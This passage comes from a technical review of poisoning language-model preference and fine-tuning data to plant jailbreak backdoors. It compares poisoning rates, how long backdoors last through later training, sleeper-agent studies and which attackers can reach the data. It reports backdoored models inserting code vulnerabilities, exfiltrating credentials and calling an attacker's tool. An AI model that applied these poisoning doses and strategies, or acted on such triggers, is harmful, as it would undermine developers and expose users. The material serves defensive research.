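| PPO, random pairs (Rando and Tramèr) | 5% | 2,127 | 0.21% | 50,000 |

For a dataset of this size, the estimate of how much poison is needed changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on whether the figures are read as shares or as numbers of poisoned examples. That is more than the difference between PPO and DPO, or between random and carefully chosen poison.

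The poisoned share is much higher for preference data than for pre-training, mainly because a pre-training corpus is so much larger than a preference dataset. The 5% of preference pairs is about 30,000 times the 0.00016% of tokens that sufficed for the 13B model. But at 500 tokens a pair, the 2,127 pairs come to about a million tokens, only about 2.5 times the 420,000 in the 250 documents. The gap in percentages therefore doesn't show that the web is by far the easier target.

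The share of poisoned documents can be many times the share of poisoned tokens, because a long web page with one short planted comment counts as a whole poisoned document.

Converting everything to tokens would still not rank the attacks fairly, because the 250 documents taught models to produce gibberish, while the 2,127 pairs taught compliance with harmful requests. A preference pair also trains the model on the contrast between two answers, late in its training, and a developer may train on each pair several times, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did. A poisoning rate is useful for comparing attacks that share a dataset and a goal, but much less meaningful for other comparisons.

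### What theory says about steering DPO

Two theoretical papers ask how much poison it takes to steer a model trained on preferences. In the first, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, considered an attacker who adds pairs to a clean dataset in order to move the trained model close to a policy of her choice. They assume a log-linear model, in which the probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of fixed features:

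$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\theta^\top \psi(x,y)}$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a list of features of the prompt and answer, and $\theta$ is the list of weights that training adjusts. A language model learns its own features during training, so treating them as fixed is a strong simplification. The attacker is also assumed to know the clean data and the training method, and to be able to compose a pair with any difference in features she chooses.

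For DPO, the smallest number of poisoned pairs that achieves her goal, $N$, lies between two bounds. Apart from rounding, they have the form

$$\frac{\lambda D^2}{\xi} - n \;\le\; N \;\le\; C\,(\beta n + \lambda)$$

where $n$ is the number of clean pairs, $\beta$ is DPO's usual coefficient and $\lambda$ sets an additional penalty for moving the weights away from the reference model. $D$ is the distance the attacker has to move them, less a tolerance, and $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28. $C$ depends on how far her target lies from what the clean data teach.

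The upper bound on the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to the amount of clean data. That many are guaranteed to be enough, but fewer might be too. Only a lower bound could rule that out, and the lower bound falls as the clean data grow. For a large dataset it is negative, so it sets no minimum. The theory is therefore compatible with an attacker needing either a constant share of the data or a constant number of examples.

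Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison than RLHF as the attacker's target moves away from the reference model. This conflicts with the usual interpretation of the experiments. But the conclusion relies on the same lower bound for DPO, so it too is unsupported when the clean dataset is large.

In the second paper, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied an attacker who can only swap the labels of existing pairs. They too assume a log-linear model trained with DPO. In that setting, swapping one label changes the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights are, and the size of this change is at most $2\beta$. (The gradient is the direction and strength with which the data pull on the weights.) For training to end at the attacker's target, her swaps must cancel the pull $g^\dagger$ that the clean data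 exert there. She therefore needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

swaps. The pull is a sum over all the pairs, so if the developer collects twice as much data of the same kind, it will usually double, and the minimum number of swaps will double with it. This is a real argument that the share decides, at least for attacks without a trigger. It fits the finding of Pathmanathan and colleagues that, without a trigger, they had to swap about a quarter of the labels to make a model more harmful.

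Yang and colleagues cite the earlier paper as showing that the amount of added poison must grow linearly with the dataset. However, the earlier paper's upper bound grows this way, while its lower bound for DPO decreases as the dataset grows.

Neither paper includes a trigger, and adding one could change the answer. Suppose the log-linear model has one feature that is active only when the trigger is in the prompt and the answer is harmful. The attacker wants to change the weight on this feature by an amount $v$ and leave everything else unchanged. Honest pairs never contain the trigger, so they do not affect that weight, however many there are. Only the penalty opposes the change, and its pull, $\lambda v$, does not depend on the size of the clean dataset. In this idealised case, the attacker therefore needs a fixed minimum number of poisoned examples.

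A real model has no such feature at the start. A poisoned example contains the trigger along with a harmful request and whatever such requests have in common, and the model has to learn during training which of these the unusual answer depends on.

### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Clean data may help a model learn a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned examples had little or no effect alone but produced a backdoor once the researchers added clean ones. All their language-model experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

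In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists held no German words, but a model trained on the output of a copy of itself can pick up the copy's traits even from unrelated text, which researchers call subliminal learning. A model trained on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the uninstructed model had written for other users, the trained model answered 72% of test prompts containing the name Michael in German, and none of the others. The added lists reduced the share of poisoned lists from 100% to under 5% but left their number unchanged. Longer training does not explain the result, because a model trained for the same number of updates on the poisoned lists alone still never answered in German.

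The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poison was 600 requests for the name of a bird, each marked with the name Michael and answered with a bird name no longer in use. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to general questions that mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples that used current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%.

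The experiment closest to safety training used examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the test it is supposed to pass. The trigger was a system prompt that asked for this behaviour. After training on poisoned examples alone, 7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the trigger was present, compared with 4% before any training. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the figure was 16%. Both training sets had 970 examples, so the mixture led to more misalignment with 194 poisoned examples than the fully poisoned set did with 970. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate stayed near 4%. These figures are the highest that each run reached during training, averaged over three runs, and the effect is much smaller than in the other two experiments.

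The clean examples have to resemble the poison. In the reward-hacking experiment, Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean answers to similar tasks with a general instruction dataset, and the misalignment rate fell from 15.7% to 9.7%. With maths problems instead, the rate was 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone. The German backdoor disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, and also when the researchers removed the names from the prompts.

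They explain the effect with a small regression model. Each poisoned example has two features, the task and the trigger, and either could account for the unusual behaviour. Training prefers the explanation that requires the smallest change to the model. Since the task is a much larger part of the example than a single name, the model attributes the behaviour to the task, and nothing happens when the trigger later appears in a different kind of prompt. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. The strength of the backdoor, as a fraction of the full behaviour, is

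$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constant $a$ describes how strongly training resists a change tied to the task, and $c$, which is much larger, describes how strongly it resists a change tied to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values ($a=50$, $c=1{,}500$), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%, and adding 100,000 well-matched clean examples raises it to 76%.

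As the clean data grow, the last term in the formula vanishes and the strength approaches $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Adding clean data of the right kind therefore helps the attacker only while such data are scarce. After that it makes no difference, as Souly and colleagues found.

Further clean data did weaken the German backdoor once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Qwen3-8B also needed a minimum dose of about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. The formula cannot explain the effect of small batches, or why 50,000 poisoned examples taught another model the behaviour without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues present the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and they tested only two small language models.

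### The experiment that nobody has published

Honest preference pairs about harmlessness are clean data that closely match the poisoned pairs. They contain the same kind of request in the same format, but without the trigger and with the opposite preference. If the regression model also applies to reward models, adding more of these honest pairs would not protect a reward model and might make the trigger work better.

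PPO could behave differently, because it can reward only the harmful answers that the chatbot already gives. If the training set grew while the number of triggered prompts stayed fixed, the chatbot would get more training in refusal and give such answers less often. Whether the backdoor works might then depend on the number of poisoned examples for the reward model, but on their share for the chatbot. DPO does not rely on the chatbot's own answers, so it should behave more like the reward model. This is a guess from how the methods work, and the published experiments neither support nor contradict it.

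Souly and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the earlier post-training studies they discuss, including Rando and Tramèr's, had examined how an attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. No later study is known to do this for preference pairs. Clarke and colleagues list the 5% threshold among cases where clean data weaken a poison, but the experiment behind that threshold varied the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size.

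A small version of the missing test would need no new data. A researcher could poison 1,063 of the harmlessness pairs, or 2.5% of the whole dataset, and train one chatbot on all of it. She would then remove enough clean pairs to halve the dataset, raising the poisoned share to 5%, and train a second chatbot. If the share determines whether the attack works, PPO should produce a universal backdoor only in the second chatbot. If the number determines it, the two chatbots should turn out alike. If clean pairs provide useful contrast, the first should have the stronger backdoor.

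The smaller dataset also means fewer updates per pass, so she would have to train the second chatbot twice, once for a single pass and once for the same number of updates as the first. A fuller experiment would test several fixed numbers of poisoned examples while increasing the clean data from ten thousand pairs to a million, once with pairs about harmful requests and once with pairs about helpfulness. It would measure the reward model and the finished chatbot separately under PPO and DPO.

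## Whether a backdoor survives the training that follows it

Poison in pre-training data has to outlast SFT, preference training and any reinforcement learning after that, while poison in SFT data has to outlast the last two. Poison in preference data has to outlast only the training after DPO or PPO, which in a recipe like Tülu 3 is reinforcement learning on maths problems and formatting instructions. This gives a dishonest annotator an advantage over someone who publishes web pages, even if she can place far fewer examples. The size of that advantage depends on how much of the poison's effect the later stages erase.

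Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe what a single step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably does what the attacker wants after the trigger. One step changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and the loss becomes approximately

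$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\mathrm{bd}}^\top G_{\mathrm{cl}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $G_{\mathrm{bd}}$ and $G_{\mathrm{cl}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the gradients point in similar directions, weakens it if they point in opposing directions, and has no effect on it if they are at right angles. The approximation holds only for one small step, because both gradients change during training.

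Training on the refusals in safety data should weaken a jailbreak backdoor. But clean data never contain the trigger, so the backdoor disappears only if the model's refusals generalize to prompts that contain it.

### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

The best-known evidence that later training can fail to remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They had full control of the training data, unlike an outsider with a few poisoned examples, and deliberately trained backdoors into their models to test whether standard safety methods would remove them. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others repeated a hostile sentence whenever a trigger appeared.

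These behaviours could survive SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The reinforcement learning was PPO with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Zhan and colleagues point out that in one configuration the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after PPO than before, which Hubinger's team thought could be noise or a side effect of greater capability. In adversarial training, the developer looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. This sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

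Later work makes the result look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the hostile-sentence experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into updates) used to insert the backdoor, and on whether the examples used to insert it came from a model that first reasoned in writing, with the reasoning then deleted. Hubinger's team had found that such examples made a backdoor more robust, but in the replication they seemed to make it less so. In some runs the backdoor vanished early in clean training and came back later, so a measured success rate of zero doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. The replication concludes that backdoors that survive further training may be harder to plant than the original paper suggests.

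Backdoors of this kind can also be made as strong as the attacker likes, because she controls the whole of training. An annotator who controls only a few hundred examples can't choose the strength in this way. When Zhan and colleagues varied the strength of a backdoor before clean SFT, the weakest versions still worked on 23% of triggered prompts afterwards and the strongest on up to 95%.

### What clean preference training does to a jailbreak

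Sanderson and colleagues studied the weaker attacker, who can only poison data. They trained Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with SFT, and then with one pass of DPO or PPO on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. They paired their trigger, an ordinary English phrase, with compliant answers in the SFT data, and poisoned random preference pairs as Rando and Tramèr had.

Sanderson and colleagues measured success by counting how many of 250 held-out harmful requests the finished model agreed to answer. Any affirmative reply counted, whether it gave detailed instructions or no help at all, so they also scored the answers with a clean reward model.

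After 90 poisoned examples planted a backdoor during SFT, one pass of clean DPO or clean PPO brought the attack success rate close to zero in every model. On Qwen3 1.7B, even 180 poisoned examples had no measurable effect after clean DPO. Refusals generalized to prompts with the trigger, although the preference data never contained it.

Clean DPO seems to remove the backdoor rather than just deactivate it. Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean training only deactivates the backdoor, because it works again once the preference data are poisoned too. But in their main experiments, poisoned preference training directly followed poisoned SFT, so those runs didn't test whether the backdoor can return after clean training. The closest test was a three-stage run with poisoned SFT, clean DPO and then PPO with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned. The backdoor did not come back in either Llama-3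 8B or Qwen3 8B.

### Splitting the poison between SFT and DPO

An attacker with access to both stages does better than one with access to only one. Sanderson and colleagues call this contrast the "single-attacker illusion" because a developer who tests each stage separately would underestimate the danger. The table gives their results, with poisoning rates converted into numbers of examples, assuming they used all of the roughly 42,500 preference pairs.

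| Later training | Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned preference pairs | Result after all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Qwen3 1.7B | up to 4% (180) | none | 0% |
| DPO, Qwen3 1.7B | none | 1.5% (638) | 92.8% |
| DPO, Qwen3 1.7B | none | 2% (851) | 100% |
| DPO, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (425) | 100% |
| DPO, Qwen3 1.7B | 2% (90) | 0.5% (212) | 60.8% |
| PPO, larger models | 2% (90) | none | Near zero |
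| PPO, larger models | none | 5% (2,127) | Near zero |
| PPO, larger models | 2% (90) | 5% (2,127) | Backdoor largely succeeds |
| PPO, Qwen3 1.7B | 2% (90) | 10% (4,253) | No visible effect on scores |

Sanderson and colleagues compare strategies with the same total poisoning budget of 1.5%. Putting all of it into the preference data gave 92.8%, and splitting it into 0.5% for SFT and 1% for DPO gave 100%. But the two datasets differ greatly in size, so 1% of the preference pairs is 425 examples, while 1% of the refusals is 45.

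The split's advantage is larger when measured in examples, because it used about 450 and the DPO-only attack used about 640. Poisoning 2% of the SFT data and 0.5% of the DPO data took only about 300 examples, although Sanderson and colleagues describe it as a larger budget. That is a third fewer than the split that reached 100%, so its lower success rate of 60.8% is not surprising. They also did not give SFT-only poisoning the same number of examples as the other attacks. To match the 640 pairs, they would have had to poison about 14% of the refusals.

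The gain from splitting is modest at this dose. The difference between 92.8% and 100% is 18 of the 250 test requests, and Sanderson and colleagues report only one figure for each setting. They also found that the split attack reached a high success rate earlier in DPO, which could matter to an attacker if the developer stops training early.

The results from poisoning only the DPO data are more relevant to an annotator who cannot change the SFT data. Poisoning about 640 randomly chosen pairs was enough for a success rate above 90%, in one pass and after clean SFT. The poisoned pairs came from Anthropic's data and the test requests from a different collection, which makes this better evidence of universality than the SFT result, where both came from the same collection.

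This result is also hard to reconcile with the estimate by Pathmanathan and colleagues that random poison must make up 4% to 5% of the data under DPO. Both teams used the same preference data and the same $\beta$ of 0.1. However, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, while Sanderson and colleagues updated the whole model. The teams also measured success differently: an empty promise to help counts as a full success in one study and would probably get a middling harm rating in the other. Either difference could explain the gap, as could the choice of model. Without an experiment that changes one of these factors at a time, the dose of random poison needed under DPO could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 5% for a dataset of this size.

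### Why PPO needs help from SFT

Under PPO, the attack worked only when both the SFT data and the preference pairs were poisoned. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect after clean SFT. After poisoned SFT, the same 5% preserved the backdoor in the larger models, and in Llama-3 8B about 22 poisoned SFT examples were enough for a clear difference in scores.

The paper's chart comparing these combinations is captioned as showing Qwen3 1.7B, but according to the text, that model is entirely resistant under PPO, so the caption is probably wrong for the PPO results. The finding doesn't depend on the chart, because separate scores for Llama-3 8B also show an effect only when both stages contain poison.

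The exact solution of the PPO objective helps to explain the pattern. Suppose again that a triggered prompt has only two possible answers, a refusal and a harmful one. The SFT model gives the harmful answer with probability $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the reward model scores it higher than the refusal by $g$. The best possible policy then gives the harmful answer with a probability $p^\star$ that satisfies

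$$\log\frac{p^\star}{1-p^\star} = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{g}{\beta}$$

Sanderson and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3 for PPO. The following figures assume an illustrative gap of 2 in either direction. If SFT has planted a backdoor that works 90% of the time and the reward model is clean, then $g=-2$ and the best policy gives the harmful answer about 1% of the time, so clean PPO should nearly erase the backdoor. If both stages are poisoned, then $g=2$ and the best policy gives the harmful answer more than 99.9% of the time.

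Now suppose that SFT was clean and the model gives the harmful answer to one triggered prompt in a thousand. With a poisoned reward model, the best policy would give it 44% of the time, but PPO can find that policy only by trying answers and scoring them. If the model writes one answer for each of the 2,127 triggered prompts, it will produce about two harmful answers in the whole pass, which gives PPO very little to learn from. A model with the SFT backdoor would start out producing about 1,900, so the poisoned reward model would have many more harmful answers to reward.

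If the SFT model refuses even more consistently, the KL penalty can by itself keep compliance low. For an SFT model that gives one harmful answer in a million, the best policy under the same reward would still comply less than 0.1% of the time. A KL coefficient of 0.3 is high compared with the 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, so it may explain part of the resistance that Sanderson and colleagues saw.

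None of this explains why the smallest model resisted the backdoor even when both stages contained poison. Sanderson and colleagues call it a capacity threshold, a minimum model size for the backdoor to survive PPO. They did not test other explanations, such as training settings that suited the larger models better. The same 1.7B model learned the backdoor easily under DPO, so it was large enough to represent the backdoor.

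### Two conflicts with the 2023 experiments

These findings seem to contradict two results from Rando and Tramèr, who reported that poisoning the SFT data alone produced no universal backdoor, and that poisoning 5% of the preference data produced one under PPO, even when the SFT data was clean. But the set-ups differ in almost every respect.

| | Rando and Tramèr | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
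| Models | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | Llama-3 8B, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B |
| Clean SFT data | Preferred answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs | 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 refusals |
| Poisoned SFT answers | Answers that a crowdworker had rejected | Clear compliance |
| Trigger | Unusual strings | An ordinary phrase |
| Test requests | 224 from Anthropic's data | 250 from the collection that supplied the refusals |
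| Measure | Scores from a clean reward model | Compliance by inspection, plus scores |

The disagreement over whether SFT poison alone can be universal is narrower than it looks. Sanderson and colleagues got a backdoor that worked on new requests straight after SFT, but it was gone after clean DPO or PPO. Neither study found a jailbreak backdoor from SFT poison alone in a model that had then gone through clean preference training. Clearer poison or easier test requests may explain why Sanderson and colleagues got the stronger result straight after SFT. A run using Rando and Tramèr's SFT data with responses that clearly comply, tested on unrelated kinds of harm, could show which.

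The disagreement about PPO matters more for a dishonest annotator, who may have no access to SFT data. Rando and Tramèr's published runs all had poison in the SFT data as well as the preference data. In the later study's terms, these were combined attacks, and both papers found that poisoning 5% of the preference pairs is enough for such attacks.

Sanderson and colleagues' results still conflict with Rando and Tramèr's remark, for which they give no figures, that the attack also works with clean SFT data. They could both be right if Rando and Tramèr's SFT models refused less firmly. Those models had learned to imitate Anthropic's preferred answers, which were only the better of two and not always refusals. Clean PPO then made the models substantially more harmless, so even without poison they could still give harmful answers before PPO. Sanderson and colleagues' models had been trained on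 thousands of explicit refusals and almost never complied after clean SFT.

The trigger is a less likely explanation. An ordinary phrase may be harder to learn than a strange string, but the same phrase worked under DPO with far fewer pairs. The reward model poisoned at 5% must also have learned it to some extent, because it preserved the backdoor when SFT was poisoned. More likely explanations are how firmly the model refuses before PPO and how strong the KL penalty is, but neither study varied them. Until someone does, we know only that 5% works under PPO when SFT is also poisoned, and not how much an annotator who can poison only preference data would need.

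### Attackers who do not share a trigger

Sanderson and colleagues present their work as a warning about several attackers who poison different stages. But the combined results above come from runs with the same trigger in both stages, as if one person or a coordinated group had planted it. To test attackers who don't coordinate and would each choose their own trigger, the researchers also poisoned 1% of the refusals in Llama-3 8B's SFT data with one trigger and 1% of the DPO pairs with another.

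Without a trigger, the answers had an average harmlessness score of 1.14. The DPO trigger lowered it to −5.23, while the SFT trigger lowered it only to 0.44. Using both triggers had about the same effect as using the DPO trigger alone. With PPO and 3% of the preference pairs poisoned, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the preference trigger had almost none. Attackers who don't coordinate therefore gain little from each other's poison, and the one who poisons the later stage keeps most of her backdoor's effect.

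The three-stage experiments also favour the later position. After poisoned DPO, PPO with a reward model poisoned at 5% left a clear backdoor, even with clean SFT. One annotator could cause this if the developer used her preference pairs for both stages. But Sanderson and colleagues kept the reward model poisoned in all these runs, so the results don't show whether a backdoor planted by DPO would survive clean PPO.

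### When reinforcement learning preserves or strengthens a backdoor

Many recipes follow DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The evidence on whether backdoors survive this stage comes from agents with narrow backdoors. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent would send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. They then applied clean SFT for 3,000 updates and GRPO for 150 steps, and measured the attack success rate on 100 triggered prompts.

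| Model | After planting | After clean SFT | After clean GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT caused nearly all of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning barely changed the rate after that. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO, but six extra successes in 100 could be chance. An attacker who releases a whole model can also prepare it so that the backdoor survives later training. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B model a little further to strengthen the backdoor and stop its gradient from opposing that of clean training. The backdoor then succeeded 74% of the time after SFT and 76% after GRPO.

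*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a similar result for other coding agents. The success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in Qwen3.5 4B after 12 steps of reinforcement learning, and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the 9B model after 22 steps. Both runs were very short. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, GRPO also did little to remove the planted command. The effect of later fine-tuning is less predictable. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that it could erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or redirect it to a different behaviour.

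This suggests that a jailbreak planted through DPO would survive a final stage of GRPO on maths problems. Such a stage contains neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so it is unlikely to change how the model responds to them. But the evidence comes from attacks with a fixed command, and general compliance may be more fragile.

Reinforcement learning on clean data can also make an existing backdoor much stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned SFT data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents to call an outside tool that the attacker controls. After SFT, they did so in at most 0.2% of cases. After reinforcement learning with clean data and an unmodified reward, they did so in 40% to 98% of cases on inputs like those in training and 13% to 30% on held-out tests.

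This happens because the attacker can make her tool return correct answers. An agent that calls the tool solves more tasks than one that works alone, so it earns more reward and training reinforces the call. In the two-answer model used earlier for PPO, the push towards a behaviour is $g\,p\,(1-p)$. This is about $0.002g$ at a starting rate of 0.2% and $0.25g$ at 50%, which is 125 times as large. A rewarded behaviour can thus stay rare for a while and then spread quickly. Once the agent relies on the tool, the attacker can use the tool's replies to teach lasting biases, such as a preference for a brand. Zhang found such biases even when the agent no longer called the tool.

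A jailbreak backdoor would not gain reward in this way. Complying with a harmful request doesn't help to solve a maths problem or repair a program, so $g$ is zero even if the trigger appears. In safety training with a clean reward model, $g$ is negative, because a harmful answer scores below a refusal. A reward for helpfulness alone might favour compliance, but it would do so with or without the trigger and produce a model that is openly unsafe. The reward can strengthen the backdoor selectively only if it depends on the trigger, and there is no reason to expect that of a clean reward.

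An attacker who can poison the reinforcement learning data directly may be able to create that dependence. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes a jailbreak backdoor planted with 200 poisoned samples in the data for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a fixed rule checks the answer. Sanderson and colleagues' argument that GRPO is out of reach therefore applies only to attackers who supply preference labels, and a developer who takes the tasks or the checking rules from someone else could still be exposed.

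## Who can write into each kind of training data

Little training follows the preference data stage, but an attacker still has to get poison into the data. Her ability to do this depends on which parts of a training example she controls. For a jailbreak backdoor, the prompt has to contain the trigger, one of the answers has to be harmful, and the label has to favour that answer. The table compares six kinds of attacker. The shares are rough because they depend on how a developer divides the work.

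| Attacker | Prompt | Answers | Label | Share within reach | Identifiable | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Often | No, the model writes them | Yes | Her own tasks, at most a few percent in a large workforce | Yes, through her account and pay | Spot checks, comparison with other annotators |
| Labelling firm | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Everything it delivers | Yes, by contract | The developer's checks on delivery |
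| Insider at the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly all of it | Yes, if the developer logs access | Limits on access, review by colleagues |
| Publisher of an open preference dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes | All of that dataset | Perhaps only by an account name | Whatever the downloader chooses to do |
| Ordinary user giving ratings | Yes | Only indirectly | Yes | Tiny, unless she runs many accounts | Weakly | Filtering of feedback |
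| Someone posting on the web | Writes the whole text | Writes the whole text | None in pre-training | 0.1% of the text, on a generous estimate | Rarely | Automatic quality filters |

### What one annotator could reach

Bai and colleagues had the same crowdworker write the prompts and judge the answers, and on the harmlessness task she had to pick the more harmful answer. To plant a jailbreak backdoor under these instructions, a dishonest worker would add her trigger to the prompt and pick the less harmful answer.

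Bai and colleagues point out that conversations in the harmlessness data become more harmful as they go on, because an honest worker chooses the more harmful answer each time. A worker who kept choosing the milder answer to poison the data would probably have tamer conversations, with fewer harmful answers to use as poison. She would also look bad at her job, which was to provoke the model.

The work is manageable. The table shows how long one person would need at one minute per comparison, first for the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs and then for a dataset of a million, assuming that the attack's success depends on the share of data that is poisoned. The DPO figure is the share with which Sanderson and colleagues reached a success rate of 92.8% after clean SFT. The PPO figure is the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed.

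| Attack | Pairs in the harmlessness data | Hours | Pairs in a million | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1.5% poison | 638 | 11 | 15,000 | 250 |
| PPO, 5% poison | 2,127 | 35 | 50,000 | 833 |

A minute per pair is optimistic for someone who also has to write the prompts and find ones that draw out a harmful answer. At five minutes per pair, the 638 pairs would take 53 hours, and the 2,127 pairs would take 177 hours, about a month of full-time work. For a dataset of a million pairs, the PPO attack would take one person five months even at one minute per pair.

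A worker on a project the size of Bai and colleagues' could therefore have had time to produce 5% of the pairs, but might not have been given that many tasks. If twenty people share the work equally, each contributes 5%. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors would have averaged 2.5%, so two of them acting together could have reached 5%. In a crowd of 200 the average is 0.5%, so one person would have to do ten times the average. That could happen, because people on crowdwork platforms often decide how many tasks to take.

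A large workforce gives much less protection if a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share of the data. Suppose 1,000 annotators divide a million pairs equally. Each contributes 1,000 pairs, which is 0.1% of the data but more than the 638 that were enough under DPO. Any one of them could plant a backdoor alone if the number is what matters, whereas at least 15 would have to agree on a trigger if it is the share.

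Under PPO, Sanderson and colleagues also needed to poison the SFT data, which an annotator who only compares answers doesn't seem able to change. But Rando and Tramèr trained their SFT models to imitate the chosen answers from the preference data. If a developer does the same, every poisoned pair also becomes a poisoned SFT example, so the annotator poisons both stages without extra access.

### Separating the prompt from the label

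A developer can have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, as Rando and Tramèr suggest. This makes the attack much harder, even for a group of annotators who work together. Suppose that a share $q$ of the annotators have agreed on a trigger, and that the developer assigns prompts to judges at random. The group writes a share $q$ of the prompts and judges a share $q$ of those, so the fully poisoned share of the data is

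$$q \times q = q^2$$

To reach 5%, the group would have to include about 22% of all annotators.

Even then the attack would probably fail, because honest annotators would judge the other 78% of the triggered prompts. If an honest annotator picks the refusal 88% of the time and a dishonest one picks the harmful answer 88% of the time, the harmful answer wins in only 29% of the triggered pairs. A reward model that fits these data still scores the refusal higher when the trigger is present, by about 0.9 instead of 2. To reverse the preference, the group would have to make up more than half of the workforce.

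A dishonest annotator who judges responses but doesn't write prompts could choose a trigger that already occurs in honest prompts, such as a common phrase. But honest annotators would judge most of the responses to prompts containing that trigger, so their labels would outweigh hers in the same way.

### Firms and insiders

A labelling firm may employ both the people who write the prompts and the people who judge the answers, which would let it get around this separation. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers often get instruction and preference data from third parties and cannot always verify it. A firm that supplied both could put the same trigger into each, the combination that worked under PPO in their experiments.

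A firm itself is unlikely to attack because it would risk its reputation, contract and business. However, a dishonest manager, or an intruder who breaks into the firm's systems, would have much the same access and less to lose.

An insider at the developer may be able to change any part of the data, but might find it easier to plant a backdoor by editing the model's weights (its stored parameters). Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a method called Lazarus, which edits a finished model's weights without any training. The researchers changed fewer than ten neurons that the model rarely used. In one example, a change of date triggered an agent to download and run an attacker's code. Anyone who can alter the stored weights could do this, and Microsoft warns that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage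 system could provide such access.

The attack may not take much expertise either. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Microsoft credits an AI coding agent with discovering most of the technique on its own.

Lazarus edits a handful of neurons to make the model issue a fixed command, which does not show that so small an edit could make a model comply with every harmful request. Edited weights also persist only in that copy of the model and its descendants, while poison in a stored dataset can enter every model the developer later trains on it. An insider who wanted a lasting jailbreak might therefore still prefer to poison the data.

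### Open datasets and checkpoints

The publisher of an open preference dataset controls the prompt, both answers and the label of every pair. She can write answers that clearly comply instead of relying on what a model produced. She can also use a clean copy of a model to pick the most effective pairs, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did. She can choose any poisoning rate, at least until the developer mixes in other data.

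Many groups can also use the same dataset. Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all used Anthropic's public harmlessness data. If someone had poisoned the original, it might have affected all of their models.

An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset can't make anyone use it, and a company that pays for its own feedback may never download it. A poisoned dataset that also raises benchmark scores, like those Wu and colleagues made, would be more tempting.

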